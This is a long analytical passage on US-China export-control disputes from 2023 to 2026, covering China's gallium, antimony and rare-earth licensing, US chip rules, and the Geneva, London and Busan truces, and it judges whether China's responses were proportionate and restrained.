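Other simplifications probably make the estimate too low. The model treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, although a factory that needs high-purity crystals cannot use raw metal. It also leaves out finished devices that foreign factories might no longer be able to supply. CSIS estimates that the US uses up to 200 tonnes of gallium a year if imported wafers, magnets and lights are included, compared with the official figure of about 20. However, the model does not account for customers switching technologies, for example from fibre-optic cable to wireless, which would reduce the loss.

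China's exports of unwrought gallium almost stopped in 2025, which provided a rough test of the model. The price rose as predicted, and by May it had reached $687 a kilogram in Rotterdam, about 2.7 times its level before the controls. But US manufacturers used 19 tonnes that year, slightly more than in 2024, when the model implied a fall of 40%. Their own stocks hardly changed, so the difference must have come from elsewhere, most likely scrap, rerouted metal and traders' stocks. Since nearly all of the modelled loss comes from missing gallium, the actual loss in 2025 was probably far below $3.1 billion. Later losses may be larger. Hart and Funaiole report a record price of $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, seven times the level before the controls, while prices in China held steady.

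### Were the replies proportionate?

A reply could be called proportionate if it does equal economic harm, takes a similar legal form or carries similar strategic weight. China's five steps do not meet these three standards equally well.

Most of China's mineral controls did far less economic harm than the US chip rules. Even a complete loss of Chinese gallium and germanium would have cost the United States about 0.014 percent of its output, and the graphite controls cost it very little. The chip rules affected China's whole advanced computing industry, though the harm is harder to express in dollars because much of it consists of AI models and factories that Chinese companies could not build.

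Antimony has probably cost American buyers the most of the five, although it gets less attention than gallium. The United States consumed about 45,000 tonnes in 2025, and net imports supplied 91% of that. Those imports would cost about $1.3 billion more at the average 2025 price than at the 2024 average. This estimate is crude, since not every buyer pays the benchmark price and some of the metal may have gone into storage. It also doesn't measure lost output. But buyers actually faced this price increase, while the $3.4 billion figure for gallium and germanium is an estimate for a hypothetical embargo.

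China's early controls were legally milder than the US rules they answered. The US chip rules were aimed at China, and BIS would refuse licences by default for some Chinese-owned factories. On paper, China's licensing rules for gallium, graphite and antimony applied to every destination and had no default refusal. Its ban on exporting magnet technology was stricter, and is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American limits on chipmaking tools, since both deny the other country the means of production. Announcement 46 matched the US approach most closely, because it named a country, refused licences by default and made foreign resellers liable. It went further in one way, barring gallium even to an American company making ordinary LEDs, whereas BIS restricted only the more powerful chips.

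How the two sides' measures compare depends on the strategic goal. The US rules matter far more for AI, because advanced chips are essential to it and gallium is not. The measures are much closer in their effect on military power. BIS justified its rules partly by the military uses of AI, and China restricted a metal that American radar needs. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that a single THAAD battery, which shoots down ballistic missiles, contains roughly 77 kilograms of gallium. The United States can expect to escape its dependence on China for the metal fairly soon. It is paying for new gallium plants, though Hart and Funaiole do not expect them to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

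### Were they restrained?

Analysts disagreed from the start about what China meant the gallium and germanium controls to achieve. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer quoted in Lu's *Symbolic or strategic?*, called them "largely symbolic", because most chips are silicon and other countries have ample deposits. Paul Triolo told the South China Morning Post that China almost certainly saw them as potential leverage for getting some of the chip controls rolled back. Joris Teer, another analyst in Lu's article, thought China had the narrower goal of influencing whether the Dutch government would let ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, keep exporting to China.

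Rasser was right that American industry would cope at first, since US gallium use rose slightly in 2024. But the controls were not purely symbolic, because they doubled the Rotterdam price and ended direct sales to the United States. Triolo's account fits China's choice of licensing, which let it offer relief later. Yet the controls brought no visible return as a bargaining chip in this period, as BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024. The controls may have discouraged even harsher US rules, but there is no way to check.

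The way China introduced the licensing rules is evidence of restraint. It gave buyers four to six weeks' notice, which they used to build up stocks. US antimony imports surged in the third quarter of 2024 as Chinese producers shipped ahead of the deadline. China also kept approving sales to other countries. Most importantly, it did not restrict the rare earths themselves, although cutting their supply could have done far more damage than the loss of gallium or germanium.

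Some of China's apparent restraint was unintended. Announcement 46 did limited damage in 2025 partly because so much metal got round it, and the Chinese government was trying hard to stop that. In May 2025 it brought together more than ten ministries, including the state security ministry, for a campaign against smuggling and rerouting. MOFCOM said that foreign organisations had "colluded with domestic lawbreakers".

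The controls also affected countries that had not restricted chips. South Korean companies told CSIS that they waited months for gallium licences and that MOFCOM refused some of them. Henkel, a German maker of adhesives, had to suspend its delivery obligations because of the antimony restrictions. China could have targeted only the United States by first banning sales to American buyers and requiring no licences for other exports, but it chose a licensing system that gave it information about, and power over, customers everywhere.

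China used little of its leverage in these 17 months, but it used technology controls to preserve that leverage for later. In January 2025 MOFCOM moved to restrict the methods for extracting gallium with special resins. One Chinese company makes as much as 90% of the world's supply of these resins, and industry sources told CSIS that exports of the best one had stopped completely. These limits did no immediate harm to gallium buyers, but they make it slower and more expensive for other countries to build their own plants, as the ban on exporting magnet technology does for rare earths.

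## Rare-earth licensing and the Geneva and London truces, February–September 2025

In February and April 2025, China extended its export licensing to more minerals, this time in response to US tariffs rather than chip rules. The April controls did more immediate damage than any from the previous two years, much of it to companies in countries that had no part in the dispute. Exports started moving again only after two truces, in Geneva in May and London in June.

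### Two replies to tariffs

On 4 February 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. The rule covered 25 products and technologies and took effect the same day, according to WorldECR's *China expands export controls on strategic metals, rare earths* (2025). The US government classes all these metals except molybdenum as critical. NTD's *China Issues New Mineral Export Controls After US Imposes Tariffs* links the rule to a new US tariff on Chinese goods. MOFCOM cited its usual grounds, security and non-proliferation, and Xinhua (2025) quoted its spokesperson as calling the controls common international practice.

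On 2 April President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs of up to 50% on most US trading partners. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes this as one of China's responses to the tariffs. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) lists the metals and their alloys, oxides and compounds. It also lists samarium-cobalt permanent magnets, and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. Other neodymium magnets needed no licence.

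The April rule applied to every destination, so carmakers in Japan and Germany needed licences just as those in Michigan did. It also took effect on the day it was published, whereas the licensing rules of 2023 and 2024 had given buyers at least four weeks to build up stocks.

### How a licence requirement became a shortage

MOFCOM had 45 working days to answer an application. If it accepted one on 7 April, the first working day under the new rule, its answer was not due until about 11 June, allowing for Chinese public holidays. Exports of the controlled magnets could therefore have stopped for two months even if MOFCOM had met every deadline.

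Customs officers also held up many magnets that were not subject to export controls. All neodymium magnets share one Chinese customs code, whether or not they contain terbium or dysprosium (SMM, *Rare earth permanent magnets' exports in May 2025*, 2025). Under Announcement 18, customs may not release goods while it has doubts about them. An exporter of cheap magnets for household appliances might therefore have to prove what the magnets were made of before they could leave the port. Industry sources told Reuters, in a report carried by GDN Online, that officers became more cautious about rare-earth cargoes even after the government had promised faster approvals.

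The table shows the effect on China's exports of rare-earth magnets of all kinds. The figures come from Chinese customs data, and those marked "about" are calculated from reported totals and percentage changes.

| 2025 | Exports to the world, tonnes | Change on a year earlier | Exports to the US, tonnes | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March, monthly average | about 5,090 | about +19% | about 620 | 12% |
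| April | about 2,630 | −45% | 246 | 9% |
| May | 1,238 | −74% | 46 | 4% |
| June | 3,188 | −38% | about 350 | 11% |
| July | about 5,580 | about +6% | 619 | 11% |

China exported less in May than in any month since February 2020. Adamas Intelligence's *China-US deal* (2025) puts the fall from March at 77%. Exports from April to June were about 7,700 tonnes lower than a year before, a drop of more than half.

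Car production suffered first. Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift in Japan on 26 May, according to a Nikkei report cited by Just Auto. Earlier in May, Ford had closed its Chicago assembly plant for a week. The company said only that it had brought forward some planned downtime, but Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* quotes a congressman who blamed a shortage of minerals used in braking systems. In June, Ford's chief executive described the supply of magnets as "day to day" in an interview reported by Naughton and Miller (2025) in *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is 'day to day'*.

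European parts makers also shut several plants and production lines, according to *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European*, from their trade association, CLEPA. CLEPA said in early June that the industry had filed hundreds of applications since April and that China had approved about a quarter. It complained that procedures varied between provinces, and that officials refused some licences on procedural grounds and asked for commercially sensitive information before granting others.

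AmCham China (2025), which represents American businesses in China, surveyed 112 members between 23 and 28 May. The rare-earth controls affected only a small number of them, but 75% of those affected said their stocks would run out within three months. AmCham warned against reading too much into this result, because tariffs were a problem for far more of its members.

### An uneven recovery

Approvals sped up in June. Amann, Piovaccari, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* that by the end of the month China had granted about 60% of the European suppliers' applications. An executive at a large American supplier said that the "full panic" of two weeks earlier had passed, while a European official said that China was approving the "bare minimum" needed to prevent stoppages. Dexter Magnetic Technologies, an American magnet maker with some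 defence customers, had received five of the 180 licences it needed, all for non-defence uses. Its chief executive said it took 45 days to get the supplier's paperwork right, followed by a wait of about 45 more.

Magnet exports reached 6,146 tonnes in August, 15% more than a year earlier, according to SMM (2025). Exports from July to September were about 2,000 tonnes above the 2024 level, which made up for roughly a quarter of the spring shortfall.

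Some companies saw much less of this recovery than the totals suggest. By September the EU Chamber of Commerce in China had helped members with 141 licence applications, of which China had approved only 19, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). Companies with straightforward cases had little reason to ask the Chamber for help, so the approval rate for these applications was probably below average. But the customs data could also overstate the recovery. They count ordinary magnets together with the controlled ones, so exports could return to normal while buyers of the strongest magnets were still waiting.

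By then officials may also have been tightening controls again. Jens Eskelund, the Chamber's president, said that he had seen no "material shift" since a summit between China and the EU in July, and StratNews Global reported that approvals had slowed. China's total magnet exports fell by 6.1% in September, and its exports to the United States fell by 28.7%. Cash (2025), in *Fall in China's exports of rare earth magnets stokes supply chain fears*, reported that MOFCOM was examining applications about as closely as it had in April. The fall in total exports would be weak evidence of tightening by itself, because it lasted one month, followed a seven-month high and left exports 17.5% higher than a year earlier.

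### Geneva: clear on tariffs, vague on minerals

By early May the United States was charging 145% on most Chinese goods and China 125% on American ones. On 12 May the two governments agreed to cut both rates by 115 percentage points. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side would remove the increases it had made after the first round in early April, suspend 24 points of that round's 34% tariff for 90 days, and keep the other 10. That left China's rate at 10% and the American one at about 30%, because the United States also had tariffs from before April.

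The other terms were much looser. China promised to take the administrative steps needed to "suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States" since 2 April. The statement does not mention rare earths or licences, and it sets no number or date for approvals. The United States made no promise about its export controls. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), published the same day, noted that other US measures would remain in place.

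American officials thought China had agreed to release the minerals. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Seed Daily, reported that resuming rare-earth exports had been a key US demand, and Reuters, carried by Deccan Herald, said the deal required China to lift its restrictions on them. But Announcement 18 applied to all countries and gave non-proliferation as a reason. Read literally, it was not a countermeasure against the United States, so China could keep it and still claim to have honoured the agreement. On 2 June, MOFCOM said in a statement published by the National Institute for South China Sea Studies that it had cancelled or suspended the measures "targeting" the reciprocal tariffs, but it did not withdraw the April rule.

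On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" the agreement. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer accused China of "slow-rolling" its compliance (CP24, 2025). Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was withholding products that industry in India and Europe needed (E&E News, *Bessent says China already violating its latest trade deal*). By then MOFCOM had not missed any deadline under its own regulation, because the earliest was still more than a week away.

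### The American measures after Geneva

China also had complaints. On 13 May, the day after the joint statement, BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's AI processors in China. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on an existing rule that bars anyone from buying, using or servicing an item covered by US export controls if they know it is connected with a violation. BIS argued that any advanced Chinese chip had probably been designed with American software or made on equipment derived from American technology, so someone had probably needed a US licence and had probably not obtained one. Companies that used the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission from BIS risked fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment.

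BIS first said in a press release that using these Huawei chips "anywhere in the world" broke US rules. It removed those words within a week but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). On 21 May MOFCOM threatened legal consequences for anyone who followed the guidance. A foreign company choosing chips for a data centre could then be in trouble with the US for using Huawei's or with China for avoiding them.

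The guidance cannot have been a response to slow licensing, because China had had barely a day to issue any licences. BIS could say that it had only explained an existing rule and that the Geneva truce did not cover export controls. China saw the guidance as a new attack on its leading AI chip, made before the tariff cuts had taken effect.

The next American measures were a response to the shortage of rare earths. In late May BIS wrote to the three main suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Together they hold over 70% of the Chinese market. Siemens's letter was dated 23 May, and Synopsys (2025) received one on 29 May. Cadence disclosed that it now needed a licence to supply such software to anyone in China. BIS normally uses such letters to restrict sales to particular customers, and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor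 Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called their use against a whole country novel. Chinese chip designers could keep running the software they had already installed, but could not get updates, patches or other services.

The US government also suspended licences to supply jet-engine technology to COMAC, the state-owned company that builds China's C919 airliner. The Standard's *US suspends sales of some US technologies to China's airplane maker COMAC*, citing the New York Times, described this as a response to the mineral controls. The government began requiring licences for exports of ethane too, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastics. On 4 June one exporter said the Commerce Department intended to refuse permission for 2.2 million barrels, according to Fortune (2025).

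MOFCOM listed the Ascend guidance, the halt to software sales and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas as breaches of the Geneva consensus (Xinhua, *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva*, 2025). The joint statement contained no American promise on export controls or visas, so none of these measures broke its wording. Slow Chinese licensing likewise broke no stated deadline.

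### London: relief in stages

The two presidents spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2025), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the new framework put "meat on the bones" of the Geneva truce. Under the framework, China would approve rare-earth exports and the United States would lift its restrictions on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines, according to Verdict (2025). The Washington Times (2025) adds that the United States would let Chinese students attend American universities.

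The exchange went in steps, so neither side had to trust the other much. The negotiators first took the framework home for their presidents to approve. Lutnick said that the two sides had signed the final terms around 24 June, but that the United States would lift its countermeasures only once the rare earths arrived (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025, *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*). That week the Commerce Department told energy companies that they could ship ethane to China but not unload it there without further permission, so China could see that the gas was on its way while the United States could still withhold it.

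On 2 July BIS withdrew the software letters, and the ethane producers received letters lifting their licence requirement. Synopsys expected to restore its Chinese customers' access within three business days, according to InnovationAus' *US lifts chip design software curbs on China*. A person familiar with the US government's discussions told Reuters that the government had "escalated to de-escalate", adding new restrictions in order to trade them away for rare earths. It was not yet clear whether COMAC's engine suppliers had regained their licences.

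This worked better than Geneva mainly because the United States waited for shipments instead of relying on a promise. China's commitment was still vague. Lutnick had spoken of removing restrictions, but MOFCOM said China would "review and approve" eligible applications in accordance with the law (CGTN, 2025), which its regulation already required. Bessent expected faster shipments to every company that had regularly received them before, though neither government announced any change to the licensing system.

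The two sides met again in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) refers to the Geneva commitments and continues the tariff suspension until 10 November. Nvidia's plan to resume H20 chip sales in China was also presented as part of the agreement, according to *China Rare-Earth Magnet Exports Septuple in June* (2025).

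### Telling a delay from a refusal

An American buyer still waiting for magnets in late May could not tell whether Chinese officials were delaying the licence to apply political pressure or were simply overworked. If officials refuse a licence, the buyer can complain about the decision, but while an application is pending, the exporting government can say that it is following its own law. The Geneva truce would have been easier to enforce if it had required China to decide a set share of applications by a certain date or to export a minimum tonnage of magnets.

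CSIS concluded that China deliberately used the slowdown to bring the United States back to the negotiating table. The customs data partly support this. If MOFCOM had just been overwhelmed, exports to all countries should have fallen by roughly the same proportion. Between April and May they fell by 53% worldwide but by 81% to the United States, and the American share recovered in June, when the London talks took place. At the end of June, European suppliers still reported that applications with American end users took longer or had low priority. MOFCOM could also move quickly when it wanted to. According to S&P Global, six-month licences for suppliers to the big US carmakers were reported on 6 June, the day after the presidents' call.

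Some of this has innocent explanations. American importers faced the 145% tariff until mid-May and had good reason to postpone orders. American customers were also more likely to have defence business, which would call for more checks under any licensing system. European applications went slowly at first too, although Europe had not imposed the tariffs. Most likely, a real bottleneck caused most of the worldwide fall, and officials put American buyers near the back of the queue until the London truce. The delay would then be both an administrative failure and a bargaining tactic, which is why each government could sincerely believe that the other had broken the deal.

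### Whether the April rule was calibrated

MOFCOM showed some restraint in April: it required licences instead of banning sales, and it did not control neodymium or praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets. China's total rare-earth exports rose by 23% in May to 5,865 tonnes, their highest in a year, according to Reuters' *China's rare earth exports jump 23pc in May despite export curbs*. MOFCOM also eased supply before most of the stoppages had become long.

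But calibration also means choosing how much harm to do, and the April rule fits that description poorly. Officials gave no notice, and customs officers could not enforce the controls on dysprosium and terbium without also stopping magnets that contained neither. Much of the shortage therefore looks unplanned. It also fell heavily on Japanese and European companies. China may have accepted the harm to them because a rule for every destination is harder to evade than a ban on one country, as the antimony trade through Thailand and Mexico had shown. If so, China chose the broad scope deliberately, but that choice showed little restraint.

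The episode is therefore weaker evidence of limited aims than the gallium and germanium licences were. It also has less to do with AI. China was defending itself against very high tariffs, as a government would want to do whether its aims were modest or large. It got the US to remove most of the April increases in return for removing its own. On chip-design software, it recovered only what it had lost in May, and the published terms of the London deal did not include the Ascend guidance.

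The April rule remained in force after London and still limits supply. The US-China Business Council surveyed its members in February and March 2026 and found that some rare earths were "nearly unobtainable", according to Kitco's *US business group says some critical minerals are 'nearly unobtainable' from China* (2026). Three-quarters of the affected companies were looking for new suppliers. Each company that finds one will be harder for China to pressure next time, so the controls have reduced China's future leverage.

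## The October 2025 controls and the exchange at Busan

The truces of spring and summer 2025 left both governments free to write new export rules, and both did so that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to unlisted subsidiaries. On 9 October MOFCOM announced controls on foreign-made goods that contained traces of Chinese rare earths. The two governments agreed at Busan on 30 October to suspend both measures for a year.

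### The affiliates rule

Before the rule, Entity List restrictions did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal entity that BIS had not listed by name. BIS worried that listed companies could set up new firms to get around the restrictions, and it kept having to add such firms to the list. The affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025) automatically applied the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies owned 50% or more. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's rules on financial sanctions.

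BIS gave an example of how far this reached. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. BIS normally refuses licences for sales to A and decides case by case for B. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the restrictions apply to C, under the stricter licensing policy used for A. If C owns half of Company D, they apply to D as well. A and B together hold only a quarter of D through C, and a seller would have to trace two layers of ownership to find them.

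A seller who shipped to D without a licence could be liable even if it knew nothing about A and B. If it was unsure of the ownership percentages, it had to establish them, find an exemption or apply for a licence. A significant stake below 50% did not trigger the restrictions, but BIS treated it as a warning sign that called for more checks. The rule took effect at once, though a temporary licence allowed certain sales to unlisted affiliates until 28 November.

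The most widely quoted estimate of the rule's reach comes from WireScreen (2025), which sells data on the ownership of Chinese companies. It counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties already on the list. Caixin put the figure in a headline, *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025). But the total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, and only about a third of the companies on the list had an active subsidiary above the threshold.

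Reports of estimates from another data company, Kharon, also differ. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that the rule could affect thousands of subsidiaries worldwide, while Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put Kharon's estimate at tens of thousands of entities. Even MOFCOM, which had good reason to stress the harm, spoke of thousands of Chinese companies, so "thousands" is probably the safest description of the number still trading.

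BIS expected few licence applications for sales to these companies. When it later suspended the rule, it estimated in the Federal Register that it would receive 245 fewer applications over the year. Many affected companies presumably bought nothing American, and sellers have little reason to apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

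The rule also added little to the limits on AI chips, because since October 2023 sellers had already needed a licence to send advanced processors to any company with a Chinese parent, whether or not BIS had listed it. The Sun expected the new rule to affect factories making older chips, along with aircraft and medical equipment. China was reacting to a wide expansion of US controls, but not to a new attempt to cut off its most advanced computing.

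### China's package of 9 October

MOFCOM answered with six notices, four of them issued jointly with the customs administration. The law firm Pillsbury summarises what each would have controlled:

- Notice 55 covered synthetic diamond and other superhard materials, including powders, wire saws, grinding wheels and equipment for growing diamond.
- Notice 56 covered equipment and parts for producing and processing rare earths.
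- Notice 57 added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and materials containing them.
- Notice 58 covered lithium batteries, materials for their electrodes, and the equipment to make them.
- Notice 61 covered certain goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths or rare-earth technology.
- Notice 62 covered the technology itself, such as design drawings and process data, and barred Chinese people from giving "substantial assistance or support" to foreign rare-earth production without a licence.

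Notice 57 brought the number of rare earths under licence to 12 of the 17, including the seven controlled since April. As in April, MOFCOM left out neodymium and praseodymium. According to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*, the battery notice covered only cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, more than those in most electric cars, but it also covered more ordinary materials, such as artificial graphite and ingredients for common cathodes.

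Notice 62 would have slowed the building of rare-earth plants outside China. In The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*, the minerals analyst Baskaran said the notice was meant to prevent leaks of technology in which China has a monopoly. The article cites MP Materials, the leading American producer, which developed its Mountain Pass mine with help from the Chinese company Shenghe Resources. Such a control would serve China's interests even if the United States had no chip rules, so retaliation is at most part of the reason for it.

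### How the rule on foreign-made goods would have worked

Notice 61 was the most novel part of the package, because MOFCOM had never before used its legal power over goods made abroad. In CSET's translation, the notice lists three cases in which a foreign company would need a Chinese licence. From the day of the announcement, it needed one to re-export a listed item that came from China. From 1 December, it would also need one to export a listed item made with Chinese rare-earth technology, or a listed item in which certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value.

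Suppose a Japanese company makes a $200 electric motor whose magnet contains 30 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. That exceeds the 20-cent threshold for a $200 product, so the company would have needed MOFCOM's permission to sell the motor to Germany. The magnet contains much more neodymium, but this would not have counted towards the threshold because neodymium was not on the list. If the German buyer had put the motor into a $10,000 machine, the threshold would have been $10, and the buyer could probably have exported the machine freely.

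Even so, the buyer would have needed to know what was in the motor. Each supplier was to declare to the next company in the chain what share of the product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. Thousands of manufacturers, including many that turned out not to need a licence, would have had to collect this information for officials in Beijing.

MOFCOM would in principle have refused exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists, and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50% or more. It would also have refused exports for any use that might improve "potential military capabilities", which could cover much civilian technology. For humanitarian uses such as emergency medicine, exporters would only have had to notify the ministry within ten working days of shipment.

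MOFCOM would have reviewed licence applications case by case if the items were for research or production of advanced chips (logic at 14 nanometres or smaller and memory with 256 or more layers), for the equipment, testing tools and materials used to make them, or for AI research with potential military uses. The controlled items included magnets and sputtering targets, which are pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit very thin films onto wafers. MOFCOM would therefore have had some control over supplies to the foreign factories that make AI processors.

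The October 2025 controls came closer to affecting AI than any of China's other mineral controls. The earlier ones had mostly hurt other industries, such as carmaking. But MOFCOM did not plan to refuse chip-related applications by default, whereas BIS does so for some Chinese-owned factories. MOFCOM also suspended Notice 61 before its rules on foreign-made goods took effect, so nobody found out how strictly officials would have applied them.

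### A mirror of the American rules

Much of the package copied American law, as Geopolitechs showed by comparing Notice 61's clauses with the corresponding US rules. The table also covers how the two countries treat subsidiaries, their own citizens and advanced chips.

| What the rule reaches | US version | Chinese version of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with domestic content | "De minimis" rule: usually above 25% of value, but as low as 0% for some items | 0.1% or more of value |
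| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Foreign direct product rule | Goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Affiliates rule: 50% ownership | 50% ownership |
| Citizens who help foreign producers | Limits on Americans supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, since October 2022 | Limits on Chinese people supporting foreign rare-earth production |
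| Production of advanced chips | Licences for 16/14-nanometre logic and 128-layer flash memory; refusal by default for Chinese-owned factories | Case-by-case review for 14-nanometre logic and 256-layer memory |

MOFCOM's defence relied on this resemblance. On 12 October it accused the United States of a "double standard" and said that the US control list had more than 3,000 items, while China's had about 900. It also said that in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid in September, BIS had put more Chinese organisations on the Entity List and issued the affiliates rule, and that the US government was going ahead with port fees on Chinese ships. MOFCOM added that "export controls are not export bans" and that licences would still be available.

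The order of events supports MOFCOM's claim that it was retaliating, though the notices cited only national security. A count of controlled items is much weaker evidence, because a short list can cover more trade than a long one. MOFCOM's strongest argument is that the United States had used similar powers against China for years. Foreign companies already needed BIS's permission to sell China certain goods made with American technology, even if the goods contained no American parts.

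### The case that it was an escalation

Notice 61 resembled the US chip rules in legal form but was much broader in scope. The main US chip rules restrict sales to China and a few other countries, whereas Notice 61 would have required a Chinese licence for a Japanese company's sale to Germany or Brazil. Magnets also go into far more products than advanced chips do. MOFCOM expected the effect on supply chains to be "very limited", but the IEA estimated that production worth trillions of dollars a year was at risk.

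The 0.1% threshold was also very low. As MOFCOM pointed out, the threshold in American law is 0% for some items, but it is much higher for most goods. The affiliates rule extended an existing list to related companies, whereas MOFCOM claimed authority over foreign manufacturing for the first time. The law firm CMS, in *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, called the package "a major escalation" of China's export-control regime.

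The two governments also disagreed about whether China had given a warning. The United States and the European Union both criticised the surprise, according to E&E News' *China imposes export controls on critical minerals ahead of Xi-Trump meet*. *Ministry reaffirms stance on rare earth export controls* (Zhu, 2025) reported MOFCOM's reply that it had notified the US government beforehand through their export control channel. US Trade Representative Greer complained that nobody in Beijing had answered the phone afterwards, but officials from the two sides held a working-level meeting on 13 October, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*. The two accounts could both be true if China gave a short formal notice, which would have left companies no time to prepare.

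On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "all critical software". The tariff would have nearly tripled the average US rate on China, which E&E News then put at 57.6%. Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025) reports that MOFCOM vowed to retaliate if the United States went ahead. The United States did not go ahead, and after Busan the White House confirmed that it would drop the tariff, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025).

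Whether the package was proportionate depends on which US measures it is compared with. It was much too broad as a response to the affiliates rule alone, which was only ten days old. Its legal design was fairly close to that of the whole system of US controls since 2022, though it had more potential to disrupt ordinary manufacturing and much less effect on the most advanced chips.

China also gave itself time to bargain. The battery controls were due to start on 8 November and the main rules on foreign-made goods on 1 December, both after the two presidents were expected to meet in October. A government that wanted mainly to stop foreign production would have had less reason to wait. The delay fits a threat that China hoped to trade for concessions, although companies also needed time to find out what their products contained.

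### Nexperia

The affiliates rule also contributed to a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The rule would have extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia, which BIS had never listed.

The Dutch government took control of Nexperia in autumn 2025, and China then stopped the company from exporting products made at its Chinese plants. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025), thought the Dutch decision was probably related to the affiliates rule. According to Trivium China (2025), MOFCOM cited Dutch court records from the case as proof that the rule had already damaged the rights of Chinese companies abroad.

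The export ban put pressure on European carmakers, although their governments had not written the US rule. It also took effect faster than a mineral control, since a factory can run out of a cheap chip in weeks and may need time to approve a replacement. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals* gives two reasons why China relented: the United States had suspended the affiliates rule, and the EU was applying intense pressure.

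On 1 November MOFCOM said it would exempt some exports, and on 9 November it said it had taken steps to authorise exports clearly for civilian use, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. The ministry did not explain how it would judge applications. As with rare earths, China restored supply but kept the power to stop it.

### What the two sides agreed

The presidents met in Busan on 30 October, after their negotiators had worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur. The two governments did not publish a joint text, as they had done after the talks in Geneva and after those in Stockholm. The terms below come from each government's statements and from the notices that put them into effect. The dates are those set in November 2025, though both governments have since extended the main suspensions into January 2027.

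| Measure | Who eased it, and how | Until when | What stayed in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | The US suspended it worldwide | 9 November 2026, with automatic return the next day | The Entity List and all existing listings |
| Port fees and related shipping measures | Both suspended theirs | One year from 10 November 2025 | The US complaint about Chinese shipbuilding, which the two sides agreed to negotiate over |
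| Fentanyl tariff | The US cut it from 20% to 10% | No end date | The other 10% |
| "Reciprocal" tariffs and China's reply | Both kept 24 percentage points suspended | 10 November 2026 | A 10% tariff on each side |
| October controls | China suspended all six notices | 10 November 2026 | Rare-earth licensing from April 2025; controls on tungsten and four other metals from February 2025 |
| Announcement 46, second clause | China suspended it | 27 November 2026 | Ordinary licensing; the ban on sales to US military users |
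| General licences | China would issue them, according to the White House | No date | The licence requirement |
| Nexperia's exports from China | China offered exemptions for civilian uses | No date | MOFCOM's power to decide which exports qualify |
| Export bans on listed US companies | China ended 15 and suspended 16 | One year for the 16 | China's power to list companies |

China also promised to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

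The fentanyl tariff was a US duty meant to make China stop the flow of chemicals used to produce the drug. The United States had imposed it in two rounds of 10% and removed one, leaving 10% in place. This lowered the average US tariff on Chinese goods from about 57% to 47% by Morrison Foerster's count, and from 59% to 49% by Wiley Rein's. MOFCOM's statement, as reported by China's State Council, described the United States as cancelling "the 10-percent so-called 'fentanyl tariffs'", which could give the impression that none remained.

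The main US chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 were not part of the exchange, but the US government loosened one of them soon afterwards. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful AI chip than the H20, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match from 15 January 2026, according to Covington (2026). A 25% tariff took effect the same day and would presumably apply to the foreign-made chips when they entered the United States for required testing. The published Busan terms do not include a promise to allow H200 sales, so it is hard to credit the decision to China's mineral controls.

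### Two accounts of one deal

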